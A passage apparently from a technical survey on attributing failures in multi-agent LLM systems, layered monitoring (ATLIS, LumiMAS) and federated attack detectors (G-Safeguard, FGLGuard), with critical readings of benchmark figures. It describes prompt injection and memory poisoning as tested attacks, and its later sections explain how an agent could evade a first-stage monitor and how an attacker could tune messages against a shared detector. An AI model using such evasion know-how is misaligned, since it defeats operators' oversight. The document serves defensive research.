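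Disagreement among the experts also does not show that every step they marked was a cause. Some marks may be mistakes, and the experts never had to defend them to one another. The definition by correction allows for several causes, because more than one step can satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues get a single answer only by choosing the earliest such step. Re-running could show which marked steps affect the outcome, but not which one an operator should repair first.

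### Tracing how errors spread

Errors can surface long after the step that caused them, so several newer methods follow information through a run instead of judging each step separately. EMFA, which Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) present in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, works as follows:

1. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer.
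2. It turns the record into a graph, with an arrow from each step that produces information to each step that uses it.
3. It follows the arrows backwards from the failure to collect the relevant steps. A language model then goes through these in order and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected.
4. It looks separately for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
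5. It takes up to two suspect steps from each search and asks the language model which correction would have prevented the failure.

In the hotel run, this should rule out step 2 as the cause, because the researcher corrected its search before anyone used the result. The false report would connect to the approval and then to the payment. The last stage relies on a model's judgement and doesn't re-run anything.

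With GPT-4o, EMFA found the labelled step in 50.0% of Who&When's generated-system runs and 32.8% of its Magentic-One runs. The published figures for CHIEF, the best earlier method, were 45.6% and 29.3%. The gain on the Magentic-One runs equals two of 58 runs, so it could easily be chance. Liao and colleagues provide better evidence for the design by removing parts of it. When a model chose the suspects directly, without the graph or the loops, accuracy fell to 29.4% and 19.0%.

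*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to recognize decisive steps from the activations of a separate language model as it reads the record. The training data came from about 2,500 successful and failed runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead prompts recent models to name the decisive step. The table shows step accuracy on Who&When.

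| Method | Generated systems | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step without the correct answer (Zhang and colleagues) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o (Liao and colleagues) | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| ReCast (Jin and colleagues) | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted (Zheng and colleagues) | 46.0% | 39.3% |

Newer models with a plain prompt did about as well as the elaborate methods. Judging by their percentages, the results in the last two rows come from only 63 and 28 test runs, which is too few to establish a new leader. The 39.3% would be 11 of 28, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 59%.

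Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the internal activations of small models as they read the records. A probe on a 7-billion-parameter model identified the step that caused the failure in 47.6% of the generated-system runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. The researchers infer that models' activations contain information about the failure that is missing from their answers. But the probe was trained on labelled runs and the prompted model was not, so some of the gap may come from the probe learning which kinds of step the labellers usually chose.

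Published scores have also been hard to repeat. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild four earlier methods that had no runnable code, but they could not match the reported results. When Jin and colleagues ran CHIEF with a different language model, its accuracy fell to 39.8% and 24.1%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an overall step accuracy of 50.0% for a method that first filters out unlikely steps, but comparing it with the other methods would require using the same runs and the same underlying model.

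On TraceElephant, ReCast found the labelled step in 35.7% of the CaptainAgent runs and 27.0% of the Magentic-One runs. The TraceElephant team's own method had reached 24.7% and 26.4% without access to the correct answer, so ReCast made little progress on Magentic-One.

Methods score much higher on benchmarks in which researchers plant the errors. ReCast, for example, reached 91.4% on Who&When Pro. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that such scores can be misleading. In two of the systems in Who&When Pro, a simple word-based classifier found 95% to 100% of the planted errors by reading each step's reasoning without the rest of the run. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a similar classifier found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Results on planted errors are therefore a weak basis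 for choosing a method for real failures.

### What complete records leave unsolved

Complete records show what each agent knew when it acted. In the hotel run, they would show that the listing gave no cancellation terms and that the verifier could have seen this. They would not settle whether to blame the researcher or the verifier.

They also do not make early errors easy to find. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, the attribution agent found the labelled step in 52% of cases when that step came late in the run and 8% when it came early. Missing information is not the main reason for the low scores on Who&When. If outputs are inadequate in 21% of its cases, a perfect reader might still solve up to 79%, well above what any of these methods achieved.

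Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied 596 failed customer-service runs on TAU-bench. Success on this benchmark depends on the final state of a database, so they could test each change an agent made. They looked for the first change after which the correct sequence of actions could no longer produce the required state. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained such a change. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible.

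In such cases, their benchmark labels the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. As a result, always naming the last step without reading anything was right in 67% to 96% of cases. The same rule did little better than chance on failures with a confirmed decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule based on position alone.

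If the trip team's planner never books a hotel, a complete record will show that the booking is missing, but not the step at which it should have happened. The operator would learn more from a list of unmet requirements than from a step number.

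## Combining monitors across a system

Attributing a failure to a step takes too much work to do for every episode, and someone first has to notice that an episode went wrong. One option is to monitor every episode lightly and inspect only the suspicious ones closely. Zhu and colleagues, who objected to applying attribution methods to agents, propose a framework for this called ATLIS (Agentic Trajectory and Layered Interpretability Stack). It appears in *Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability* (2026), their position paper for the machine learning conference ICML.

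### The ATLIS proposal

Zhu and colleagues argue that developers should build interpretability into an agent's planning, tool use and memory from the start, instead of adding it after a deployment fails. They say that agents are opaque in their behaviour, internal mechanisms, coordination and safety, and that each kind of opacity calls for its own methods. They also argue that interpretability should continue throughout a system's life, because a one-time audit is not enough. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) takes a similar view, arguing that explanations now have to cover users, agents and outside digital resources together.

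ATLIS, a framework that originated at the Vector Institute in Toronto, combines five layers of analysis with five stages: pre-deployment, deployment, runtime operations, incident response and post-incident learning. The table summarises two of the stages, based on the institute's chart *Agentic Lifecycle & Integrated Interpretability Stack for Agentic Systems*.

| Layer | Runtime operations | Incident response |
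|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time behavioural monitoring | Comparing actions with a baseline | Judging severity and isolating the actions involved |
| 2. Mechanistic circuit analysis | Sampling activations at critical decisions | Looking for a cause inside the model |
| 3. Abstraction-level bridging | Comparing reasoning traces with the expected planning | Linking the failure to errors in planning or memory |
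| 4. Multi-agent analysis | Watching messages, delegation and shared resources | Working out whether one agent failed or the coordination did |
| 5. Safety and alignment | Checking actions against limits, with responses from a log entry to a shutdown | Containing the harm and bringing in people |

Before deployment, developers test the agents, map their circuits and set the limits. During deployment, they record what normal operation looks like, with people closely involved. After an incident, they revise the baselines, thresholds and rules. According to Vector Institute, continuous behavioural monitoring takes little compute, but full circuit extraction takes a lot, so developers leave it until an incident occurs.

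The ICML slides illustrate how ATLIS should work with an example in which a system's referrals to palliative care begin to diverge. Layer 1 flags the drift, layers 2 to 4 trace it to the weighting of memories and a handoff, and layer 5 brings in a clinician. Neither the abstract nor the slides report recall, a false-alarm rate or a measured cost, and there appears to be no test of the whole framework.

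The evidence for its parts is uneven. The TraceElephant experiments support designing for interpretability early, since attribution methods found more of the labelled steps when the logs included each agent's inputs. Layers 2 and 3 are much less developed. ATLIS calls for developers to trace incidents to particular circuits and then update those circuits, but Aghzal and colleagues could not find a small set of components that controlled a simple failure in a small web agent. A company could use probes for the sampling in layer 2 but would have no dependable method for the repairs.

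### LumiMAS

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) implements a narrower version of the idea in working software. A lightweight detector checks every run, and language models examine the runs it flags. Both stages use only logs, so the operator does not need access to any model's internals.

LumiMAS records seven kinds of event: the start and end of the application, the start and end of each agent's task, every call to a language model, every use of a tool, and errors. The entries include the input and output text, the agent's memory, the time taken and the number of tokens used.

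The detector consists of three autoencoders, networks trained to compress their input and then rebuild it. The first receives 35 numbers for each agent's task, such as its duration, token counts, tool failures and repeated actions. The second receives a vector representing the meaning of each model output. The third combines the compressed versions from the first two. All three learn only from normal runs, so they should be worse at rebuilding abnormal ones. The detector raises an alarm when the mean squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version exceeds a threshold.

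Solomon and colleagues collected over 2,000 normal runs of each application. They set the threshold with a further 200 runs, half of them failures, so an operator who copies the method needs some examples of failure too.

LumiMAS was tested on seven applications, including a trip planner with three agents. The table gives the combined detector's results on the five built with the CrewAI platform, with GPT-4o-mini running the agents.

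| Failure | How it arose | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Agents answered questions about a text | 65% | 12% |
| Bias | Questions invited stereotyped answers | 65% | 33% |
| Direct prompt injection | The user's input contained malicious content | 84% | 24% |
| Indirect prompt injection | A web page lured an agent into following deceptive links | 94% | 6% |
| Memory poisoning | The agents' database contained false information | 61% | 65% |

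For memory poisoning, the detector flagged normal runs slightly more often than poisoned ones. Another design, which merged the two kinds of data before compressing them, raised recall to 82% and cut false alarms to 38%. But it raised false alarms for hallucination from 12% to 33%, so neither design was better in every case. GPT-4o, prompted to judge each agent's input and output, was more accurate than the combined detector on bias (91% against 66%) and memory poisoning (80% against 48%), but less accurate on the other three problems.

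Averaged over all the tests, with three kinds of direct injection counted separately, the combined detector had 77% recall and a 27% false-alarm rate. Few operators could investigate about a quarter of their normal runs. Solomon and colleagues describe the false-alarm rate as low, and it was lower than the average for any existing method they tested, although LumiMAS's own text-only detector did slightly better (25%).

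The detector's main advantage is that it needs little time and compute. It took an average of 0.057 seconds per run and used no tokens, while the fastest language-model judges took 8.4 seconds. Training took a little over an hour on an ordinary processor.

Updates to the agents can invalidate the baseline. When the experimenters gave the trip planner a weather tool that the training runs lacked, false alarms rose from 25% to 89%. Rewording one agent's description raised them only to 27%. This is good evidence for the ATLIS claim that monitoring has to continue throughout a system's life, since an audit of the detector before the new tool was added would have missed the problem.

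After an alarm, one language-model agent assigns the run to one of the five failure types or calls it normal, which cancels the alarm. If the alarm stands, a second agent names the agent that introduced the problem and explains how it spread. The second agent traced attacks better than the judges did, but traced hallucination and bias slightly worse. It names only an agent, which is easier than finding the step.

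An automatic scorer gave the explanations an average of 7.5 out of 10, and three experts gave a sample of them an average of 7.3. But the scorer and the experts disagreed about which kinds of explanation were best. The scorer rated explanations of direct injection highest (8.1) and those of bias lowest (6.9), while the experts rated bias highest (7.6) and direct injection lowest (6.9). The automatic score is therefore a poor guide to which explanations to trust.

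Other detectors use different evidence. AcMAS reads activations, and some detectors learn from the network of messages between agents. Their evaluations used different agents and attacks, so the results do not show which approach is best.

### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose an operator runs 1,000,000 episodes, of which 100 are bad. The first monitor has 45% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, like the best decision probe in Mohsin and Rahman's collusion tests. A slower second check has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and it examines only what the first monitor flags. If the two make independent errors, the results are:

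| | Bad episodes | Good episodes | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| First monitor flags | 45 | 9,999 | 0.45% |
| Both monitors flag | about 40 | about 100 | 29% |

An investigator would have to open more than 200 episodes to find a bad one after the first stage, but only three or four after the second. The second check runs on only about 1% of all episodes, so it can use many more resources per episode than the first.

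However, 55 bad episodes never reach the second check, so even a perfect second check could find only the 45 that the first monitor flagged. An agent trying to avoid detection therefore needs to get past only the first monitor.

An operator can reduce this loss by making the first monitor more sensitive. If a lower threshold gave it 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, the second check would have to read about 100,000 episodes instead of 10,000. It would confirm about 72 bad episodes and wrongly confirm about 1,000 good ones. Running the second check on every episode would catch 90 bad ones, with 9,999 false alarms and about a hundred times as much reading as in the original setup.

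Random checks of unflagged episodes find few of the bad episodes that the first monitor missed. A sample of 10,000 would contain 0.56 such episodes on average. Random checks are better for discovering a common kind of failure that the first monitor cannot detect.

LumiMAS was tested on sets in which half the runs were failures. If its average rates held for the million episodes, its detector would flag 77 bad episodes and about 267,000 good ones. Hallucinations are probably far more common than one episode in 10,000, so a larger share of the flags for them would be correct. For rare attacks, the detector would need a much stricter threshold, which would lower its recall.

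### When monitors make the same mistakes

The drop from 9,999 false alarms to 100 depends on independent errors. If both monitors have a false-alarm rate of α, and their false alarms have a correlation of ρ, the chance that the second monitor also flags a good episode that the first has flagged is

α + (1 − α)ρ

With α at 1%, even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit:

| Correlation ρ | Good episodes that both flag | Share of final alarms that are bad |
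|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 5,049 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 0.4% |

In the last row, the second check removes no false alarms and still loses a few of the bad episodes.

Overlap on the bad episodes matters less. The second check would miss ten of the 100 if it examined them all, so it confirms between 35 and 45 of the 45 that the first monitor catches, depending on how many of the ten are among them. Shared misses do more harm when the operator raises an alarm if either monitor flags an episode. Two independent monitors would then catch 94.5 bad episodes on average, but only 90 if the first also missed all ten that the second missed. That arrangement would also flag up to about 20,000 good episodes.

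In LumiMAS, a second check by a language model cut the combined detector's average false-alarm rate from 28% to 10% over the seven failure tests on CrewAI, but it also lowered recall from 76% to 68%. The largest loss, from 100% to 83%, was on an attack that exhausts the system's resources. Solomon and colleagues call the loss of recall slight, which is hard to accept for that attack.

On the bias application, the detector wrongly flagged 37 of 100 normal runs, and the language model's check cancelled only six of those false alarms, leaving 31. In a separate test, the language model had correctly classified 95% of normal runs. At that rate, only about two false alarms would have remained if its errors had been independent of the detector's.

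The classifier may misjudge the same runs as the detector. Or it may flag most runs of this application as suspicious because the questions are about stereotypes, even when the agents answer them well. Its results on the other 63 normal runs would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, an operator cannot reliably estimate the combined false-alarm rate by multiplying rates measured elsewhere.

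Monitors that read the same evidence are likely to make the same mistakes. If two monitors read the same record, the limit derived earlier, β ≤ α + d, also applies to their combined decision, and only new evidence can raise it. In the trip example, a second language model that reads the saved notes will find the same harmless arrival time as the first, but a program that checks the booking with the airline will detect that the date is wrong.

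Even if the second check uses a different language model, its errors may still overlap with the first monitor's. The three models in Gao and colleagues' labelling test, for example, shared tendencies that people did not. Operators should therefore measure the overlap on their own normal runs by applying the second check to a sample that includes everything the first monitor flagged.

### What each layer needs to see

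ATLIS assumes broad access to the system. But many companies use models through an interface that returns only text, and their agents may interact with other parties' agents. The table shows what would remain of each layer with such limited access.

| Layer | Evidence it requires | Own agent, rented model | Another company's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Behaviour | Actions, their order and timing | Available | Only its messages and requests to the operator |
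| 2. Circuits | Weights and activations | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| 3. Bridging | Internals, plans and reasoning | Plans and any reasoning the provider returns | Whatever the other company discloses |
| 4. Coordination | Messages, delegation and use of shared resources | Available among its own agents | The operator's side of the exchange |
| 5. Safety | Actions, and a way to stop them | Available for tools the operator controls | The operator can refuse requests |

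With a rented model, layer 2 is unavailable and layer 3 loses its link to the model's internals. Layers 1, 4 and 5 can still work if the operator keeps good logs. The LumiMAS experiments, for example, used OpenAI models and didn't need their activations. Changing the model can still affect the results. The combined detector's accuracy on hallucinations was 76.5% when GPT-4o-mini ran the agents, but 60.5% with o3-mini. Solomon and colleagues suggest that o3-mini's shorter logs gave the detector less information.

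Deeper inspection after an alarm also depends on what the operator saved beforehand. A company that runs its own model can recompute the activations later if it has kept the exact version of the model and all the text the model read, but a log of actions alone is not enough. Outside investigators also need the model itself, which METR did not have for most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

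When the other agent belongs to another company, even the first stage is weak. If the travel company's monitor flags a hotel chain's agent for repeatedly changing its prices during a negotiation, the travel company can break off the deal. But it cannot read the hotel agent's logs to find out whether the cause was a software fault, a compromised memory or an instruction to raise prices. The hotel chain has those logs, but its own monitor may not have flagged anything.

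## Federated training of a monitor across organisations

A trained monitor mainly recognises the kinds of failure in its training data, and no single organisation sees every kind. The hotel chain may have records of attacks through its price database, while the travel company has records of web pages that trick its researcher. A monitor trained on both sets of records might protect both companies. But the records contain customers' requests, results from internal tools and details of how each company works, so neither company will want to hand them over. Federated learning lets the companies train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of the records.

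### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed the standard method for phones, which hold private text and photos. A central server coordinates the participants, called clients. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model, with weights w_t, to all clients or a random sample of them.
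2. Each client trains the model on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Client k returns its new weights, w_k.
4. The server averages the returned weights, so that clients with more data count for more:

w_{t+1} = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here n_k is the number of examples client k holds and n is the total. If every client took a single training step on all its data, the average would equal one step on the pooled data. With several local steps the match is only approximate, but training took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication in the experiments.

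Averaging works because all clients start each round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of two networks was a bad model if they had started from different random weights, but if they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network.

### Agents as nodes, messages as edges

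The shared model in this case is a detector that works on graphs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, treat each agent as a node and each channel between two agents as an edge. After every round of messages, their detector works as follows:

1. A text-embedding model turns each agent's statements so far into a vector, and does the same for the messages sent along each edge.
2. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector with information from the agents that send it messages. Each further layer of the network brings in information from one link further away.
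3. A classifier turns the updated vector into a probability that the agent is under attack.
4. The software cuts the outgoing links of flagged agents for the next round.

Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to book a particular hotel, and the trip team's researcher passes it on. The planner's own text may look normal, but the network can also use what the researcher wrote.

Wang and colleagues trained the detector on conversations they generated with some agents set up as attackers, so they knew the correct label for each agent. In one test, GPT-4o-mini agents arranged in a chain answered commonsense questions. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 45.9% without the detector and 27.5% with it. The rate was already 29.1% in the first round, so the detector mostly stopped the attack from spreading.

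### How FGLGuard works

G-Safeguard's developers could train on one large set of labelled conversations because they had generated them all. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such a detector carries over to other agents. Trained on synthetic attacks, the detector had an AUROC of 0.999 on attacks of the same kind, but 0.51 on Agent-SafetyBench, where agents behave unsafely without a planted attacker. The same network reached 0.70 after retraining on runs from that benchmark. Like Jiao and Anderson's probe, the detector therefore has to be trained on runs like those it will monitor.

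FGLGuard, which a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, presented in September 2026, trains its detector by federated learning. Each client turns its episodes into graphs. A judge model labels each whole episode safe or unsafe, and every agent in the episode gets that label. The detector is small, with about 500,000 parameters.

In the published formulas, every edge into an agent carries the same data, which are the receiving agent's own recent statements. These data can affect how evenly the network weighs the senders, but not which sender gets the most weight.

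In round r, client k starts from the shared model θ_r and minimises

L_k(θ) = prediction error on its own agents + (μ/2)‖θ − θ_r‖²

with μ = 0.01. The second part is the proximal term, which makes it costly to move far from the shared model. Without it, a client that has no unsafe episodes could lower its error by learning to call everything safe.

The proximal term mainly limits changes to weights that the client's data barely determine. Suppose the prediction error for a single weight θ is (h/2)(θ − θ_k)², where θ_k is the best value for the client's data and h is how sharply the error rises away from it. Adding the proximal term moves the minimum from θ_k to (hθ_k + μθ_r)/(h + μ), where θ_r is the weight's value in the shared model. With μ = 0.01, the minimum moves about 1% of the way towards θ_r if h is 1, and halfway if h is 0.01.

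The server then averages the clients' models, but it gives each domain (a type of deployment, such as customer service) the same total weight:

a_k = (1/D) · N_k / (total nodes of all clients in k's domain)

D is the number of domains and N_k is the client's number of nodes, with one node for each agent in each episode. The table shows the weights for two clients in one domain and a third client in another.

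| Client | Domain | Nodes | Weight by domain | Weight by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 800 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| B | 1 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| C | 2 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Client C has as much influence as the other two together. This prevents larger domains from outweighing a small one, but it also makes the shared model depend heavily on 100 nodes (25 episodes with four agents each). If all clients belong to one domain, the formula reduces to federated averaging.

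After 40 rounds, each client scores some held-back episodes and sends the server each one's score and label. The server picks the threshold with the highest recall among those that flag at most a set share of safe episodes, 10% in the live tests. This limit is guaranteed only for the episodes used to choose the threshold. On Agent-SafetyBench, the clients hold back 160 episodes, of which about 88 are safe, so the threshold can flag at most eight of them. If it flags eight, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%.

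When an agent is about to act, FGLGuard also checks the agents that send it messages. The score it compares with the threshold is

ŝ_j = max(s_j, highest s_i among the agents i that send messages to j)

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the scores are 0.8 for the researcher, 0.3 for the verifier and 0.2 for the planner. If the researcher sends its notes directly to the planner, the planner's payment scores 0.8 and FGLGuard blocks it. If the notes reach the planner only through the verifier, the payment scores 0.3 and goes ahead, because this check looks back only one link. Taking the maximum also raises scores in good runs, so the server has to set the threshold on ŝ instead of s.

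A blocked agent may rewrite its output once. If the new version still scores too high, the system refuses the request.

On Agent-SafetyBench, Yu and colleagues applied the guard only to final answers. Checking tool calls as well lowered task completion from 72.5% to 66.4% and changed the safety score by only one percentage point. But that score counts an unsafe episode as safe if the guard blocks the final answer, even if a harmful tool call has gone through. In the trip example, the guard could block the planner's confirmation message after the planner had paid, and the episode would still count as safe.

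### Does federation beat pooling?

Yu and colleagues tested detection on Agent-SafetyBench (2,000 runs), R-Judge (568 recorded runs with human labels) and AgentDojo (239 runs with hidden instructions in tool results). They split each benchmark's training runs at random among four clients. The table gives AUROC as a percentage.

| Detector | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
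| G-Safeguard, synthetic training data | 51.2 | 63.0 | 60.5 |
| Each client trained alone (average) | 66.6 | 76.2 | 58.4 |
| G-Safeguard, pooled data | 69.5 | 81.0 | 67.6 |
| Federated averaging | 70.5 | 85.0 | 65.3 |
| FGLGuard | 72.6 | 89.5 | 68.0 |

FGLGuard outperforms the centrally trained detector in the table, which shows that this detector was not the best possible one for the pooled data. The FGLGuard paper concludes that the method exceeds the ceiling set by centralised training, but a result for pooled data is a ceiling only if nobody could use the data better. A company that held all the records could divide them into four parts and run FGLGuard on its own computers, so pooling, if done well, can never be worse than federation.

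The comparison also does not isolate the effect of federation. With only one domain, FGLGuard differs from plain federated averaging only in the proximal term, which accounts for 2.1, 4.5 and 2.7 points on the three benchmarks. Without that term, federated averaging scored higher than the pooled detector on two benchmarks and lower on the third. The proximal term may reduce overfitting, which would help a pooled detector too. FGLGuard also builds its node vectors differently from G-Safeguard, and it is unclear whether the pooled detector used the new vectors. A fairer test would train FGLGuard's network on the pooled data with a comparable restraint on its weights.

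The gaps are also small for the size of the test sets, and only the R-Judge lead looks large enough to take seriously. The AgentDojo test set has 18 unsafe and 29 safe runs, so FGLGuard's lead of 0.4 points there amounts to about two of the 522 pairs of one unsafe and one safe run. The standard error of a single AUROC is about 8 points on AgentDojo, 3 to 4 on R-Judge and 3 on Agent-SafetyBench. Yu and colleagues averaged over five training runs, but this does not reduce the error from having few test cases.

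A second experiment, with eight clients from four domains, gave a closer comparison because the pooled detector learned from exactly the same episodes as the federated one, with the same amount of training.

| AUROC | Synthetic tool attacks | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, weighted by domain | 0.998 | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.589 |
| Pooled | 0.998 | 0.662 | 0.798 | 0.619 |

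Here, federated training performs about as well as training on pooled records, which is more believable than if it had performed better. That is enough in practice, since the companies cannot pool their records anyway.

The case for weighting by domain is weaker. Yu and colleagues report that weighting by size lowered the AUROC to 0.713 on R-Judge and 0.519 on AgentDojo. But they also state that each domain contributed exactly 1,000 nodes, in which case both formulas give every domain a quarter of the weight and should produce practically the same model. Even if the size-weighted version counted episodes instead of nodes, the fall in R-Judge's score is hard to explain, because its weight would have risen from 25% to 30%.

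In live tests on AgentDojo, FGLGuard cut the attack success rate from 40.1% (confidence interval 33% to 46%) to 23.0% (18% to 28%). This is the most convincing evidence that the guard is useful, because the intervals do not overlap and a program checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The rate with the pooled detector was 26.2%, too close to FGLGuard's to tell which is better. The share of ordinary tasks solved rose from 57.5% to 65.0%, but these figures fit 23 and 26 tasks out of 40, so the rise may well be chance.

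When each client trained its guard alone, the attack success rate averaged 31.7% and ranged from 15.9% to 39.8%. Part of this spread probably comes from the thresholds. If the clients held back a tenth of their AgentDojo runs, as they did on Agent-SafetyBench, each had only about three safe runs for setting its threshold. Companies might get some of the benefit of federation by sharing only scores and keeping their own detectors.

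The guard takes about 50 milliseconds per check on an ordinary processor. It flagged at most 5% of harmless episodes in six tests of general ability, while a language-model judge flagged 17% to 54%.

### When organisations see different attacks

The main experiment does not test the problem that motivates federation, because Yu and colleagues divided the runs at random, so each client had examples of roughly everything.

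In another test on Agent-SafetyBench, Yu and colleagues sorted the runs so that each client had mostly safe or mostly unsafe ones. In the extreme version, half the clients had no unsafe runs. The AUROC was 0.578 with the proximal term, 0.522 with plain federated averaging and 0.509 for clients training alone, while pooled training stayed at about 0.70. Even with the proximal term, federation therefore closed only about a third of the gap between training alone and pooling. Their claim that federation recovers most of the benefit of pooling under such imbalance does not hold in this case, where a company most needs the others' examples.

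The four-domain experiment is closer to the motivating problem. A detector trained on one domain scored 0.54 to 0.57 on average in the others, while the federated detector did better in every domain. On the three benchmarks in the first table, the federated detector did about as well as one that a client trained alone on that benchmark (0.673 against 0.666, 0.797 against 0.762, and 0.589 against 0.584), although the amounts of training data differed. A member would therefore gain some ability in other domains while losing little in its own.

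However, the domains are separate benchmarks with different tasks and record formats. Nobody tested whether a hotel chain's experience of an attack helps a travel company detect that attack when it first appears against the travel company's own agents. To test this, an experimenter would give several clients the same kind of agents, remove one type of attack from one client's records, and measure how well the shared detector catches that attack at that client.

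The Agent-SafetyBench results are less certain because the same judge model labelled the runs for both training and testing, so a detector can score well by copying the judge's mistakes. When GPT-5 relabelled samples of 100 runs, its agreement with the judge had a kappa of 0.38 to 0.43. In one sample, each model labelled 62% of the runs safe. At those rates, a kappa of 0.4 means that they agreed on about 72 of 100 runs and disagreed on the other 28. The problem does not affect R-Judge, which has human labels, or AgentDojo.

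As in the LumiMAS tests, unsafe runs are far more common in the benchmarks (38% to 53%) than in real use. In a test with 5% unsafe runs and uneven clients, the detector had 22% recall at a 10% false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 runs, it would catch 11 of the 50 unsafe ones and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 safe ones.

All these tests simulated the clients on one computer. Real companies would differ in their tools, languages and logging habits, and the detector is sensitive to such differences. When Yu and colleagues switched the agents from GPT-5-nano to the smaller Qwen3-8B and retrained, FGLGuard's AUROC on Agent-SafetyBench fell from 0.726 to 0.637. With teams of three agents instead of four, the AUROC was 0.550, probably because few agents in these sparsely connected teams exchanged messages.

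### What updates and scores can reveal

The model updates that an organisation shares can reveal private information even if its records never leave, because the updates are computed from those records. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose input is a list of the words a user has typed. A non-zero change to a word's weight reveals that the user typed that word.

FGLGuard's inputs are text embeddings. Yu and colleagues refuse to let clients share these, because software can turn them back into nearly the original text. But the first layer of the detector multiplies each agent's input vector xᵢ by a matrix W, and the gradient for that matrix is

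∂L/∂W = Σ gᵢ xᵢᵀ

where gᵢ is an error signal for agent i. Every row of the gradient is a weighted sum of the input vectors. If an update came from a single agent, each row would simply be a multiple of that agent's vector. Two passes over hundreds of episodes mix the vectors and make them much harder to separate. Still, Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Agent Optimization*, describe attacks on language models that recover training text exactly or from large batches. Nobody appears to have tried such an attack on FGLGuard.

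The scores and labels sent to set the threshold reveal more directly what a company's data contains. If a company sends 40 score-label pairs and 18 are labelled "unsafe", the server's operator learns that the judge considered 45% of those episodes unsafe, which the company may not want competitors or regulators to know. The operator also has the detector, so if they obtained a transcript that they suspected came from the company, they could compute its score and look for the same number in the company's list. A match to many decimal places would be strong evidence that the company held that episode, and would show how the judge had labelled it.

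FGLGuard's clients send the server individual scores. They could reveal much less by sending counts, because the server needs only the total numbers of safe and unsafe episodes above each possible threshold. FGLGuard also has no formal guarantee, such as differential privacy, limiting how much anyone can learn about a single episode from what a client sends. "Privacy-preserving" in the paper's title means only that the raw records stay with the clients.

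### What a dishonest participant could do

Yu and colleagues assume that every client follows the rules. A client that broke them could disable the guard by reporting false scores. On Agent-SafetyBench, each client holds back about 22 safe episodes, for a total of about 88 across all clients. If one client reported scores of 0.999 for nine of its safe episodes, any threshold at or below 0.999 would flag at least 9 of the 88, or 10.2%, and break the 10% budget. The server would have to set the threshold above 0.999, so the guard would almost never block anything.

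A client could also manipulate the shared model. The average doesn't limit the size of an update, so a client with a weight of 0.1 can shift the model by a given amount by sending a change ten times as large. A client with a weight of 0.5 needs to send a change only twice as large. Yu and colleagues prove that a domain gains no influence by adding episodes or splitting into more clients. But client B in the earlier example could raise its weight from 0.1 to 0.33 by claiming to belong to a domain of its own, which would bring the number of domains to three. It could also exaggerate its number of nodes, unless someone can check the count without seeing the records.

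Every participant receives a complete copy of the detector, so an attacker could join, send honest updates, and privately rewrite a malicious message until its score fell below the threshold. The attacker could then use that message against every other member.

A server can defend against some of these attacks, for example by limiting the size of updates or discarding outliers. But an organisation that sees unusual attacks may have good reason to send unusual updates, and the other organisations need those updates most. Yang, Kou and colleagues also point out that encrypting each client's update to hide it from the server makes it harder to check the update for manipulation.

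### When one run spans two organisations

Every client in FGLGuard holds whole episodes. But if the travel company's planner negotiates with the hotel chain's agent, the episode is a single graph, and each company holds only a fragment of it. *Privacy-Preserving Graph Machine Learning from Data to Computation* (2023) explains the difference with molecules. Two drug companies can train on their separate collections without losing any connections, because no chemical bond joins a molecule in one collection to a molecule in the other. When clients hold fragments of one graph, connections do run between the fragments, and a model that ignores them may perform worse.

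According to *Federated Graph Machine Learning* (2022), in many such problems no client sees those connections. Agents have an advantage here because both sides can record the messages they exchange. But if poisoned data from a pricing agent caused the hotel agent's behaviour, the pricing agent would not appear in the travel company's graph.

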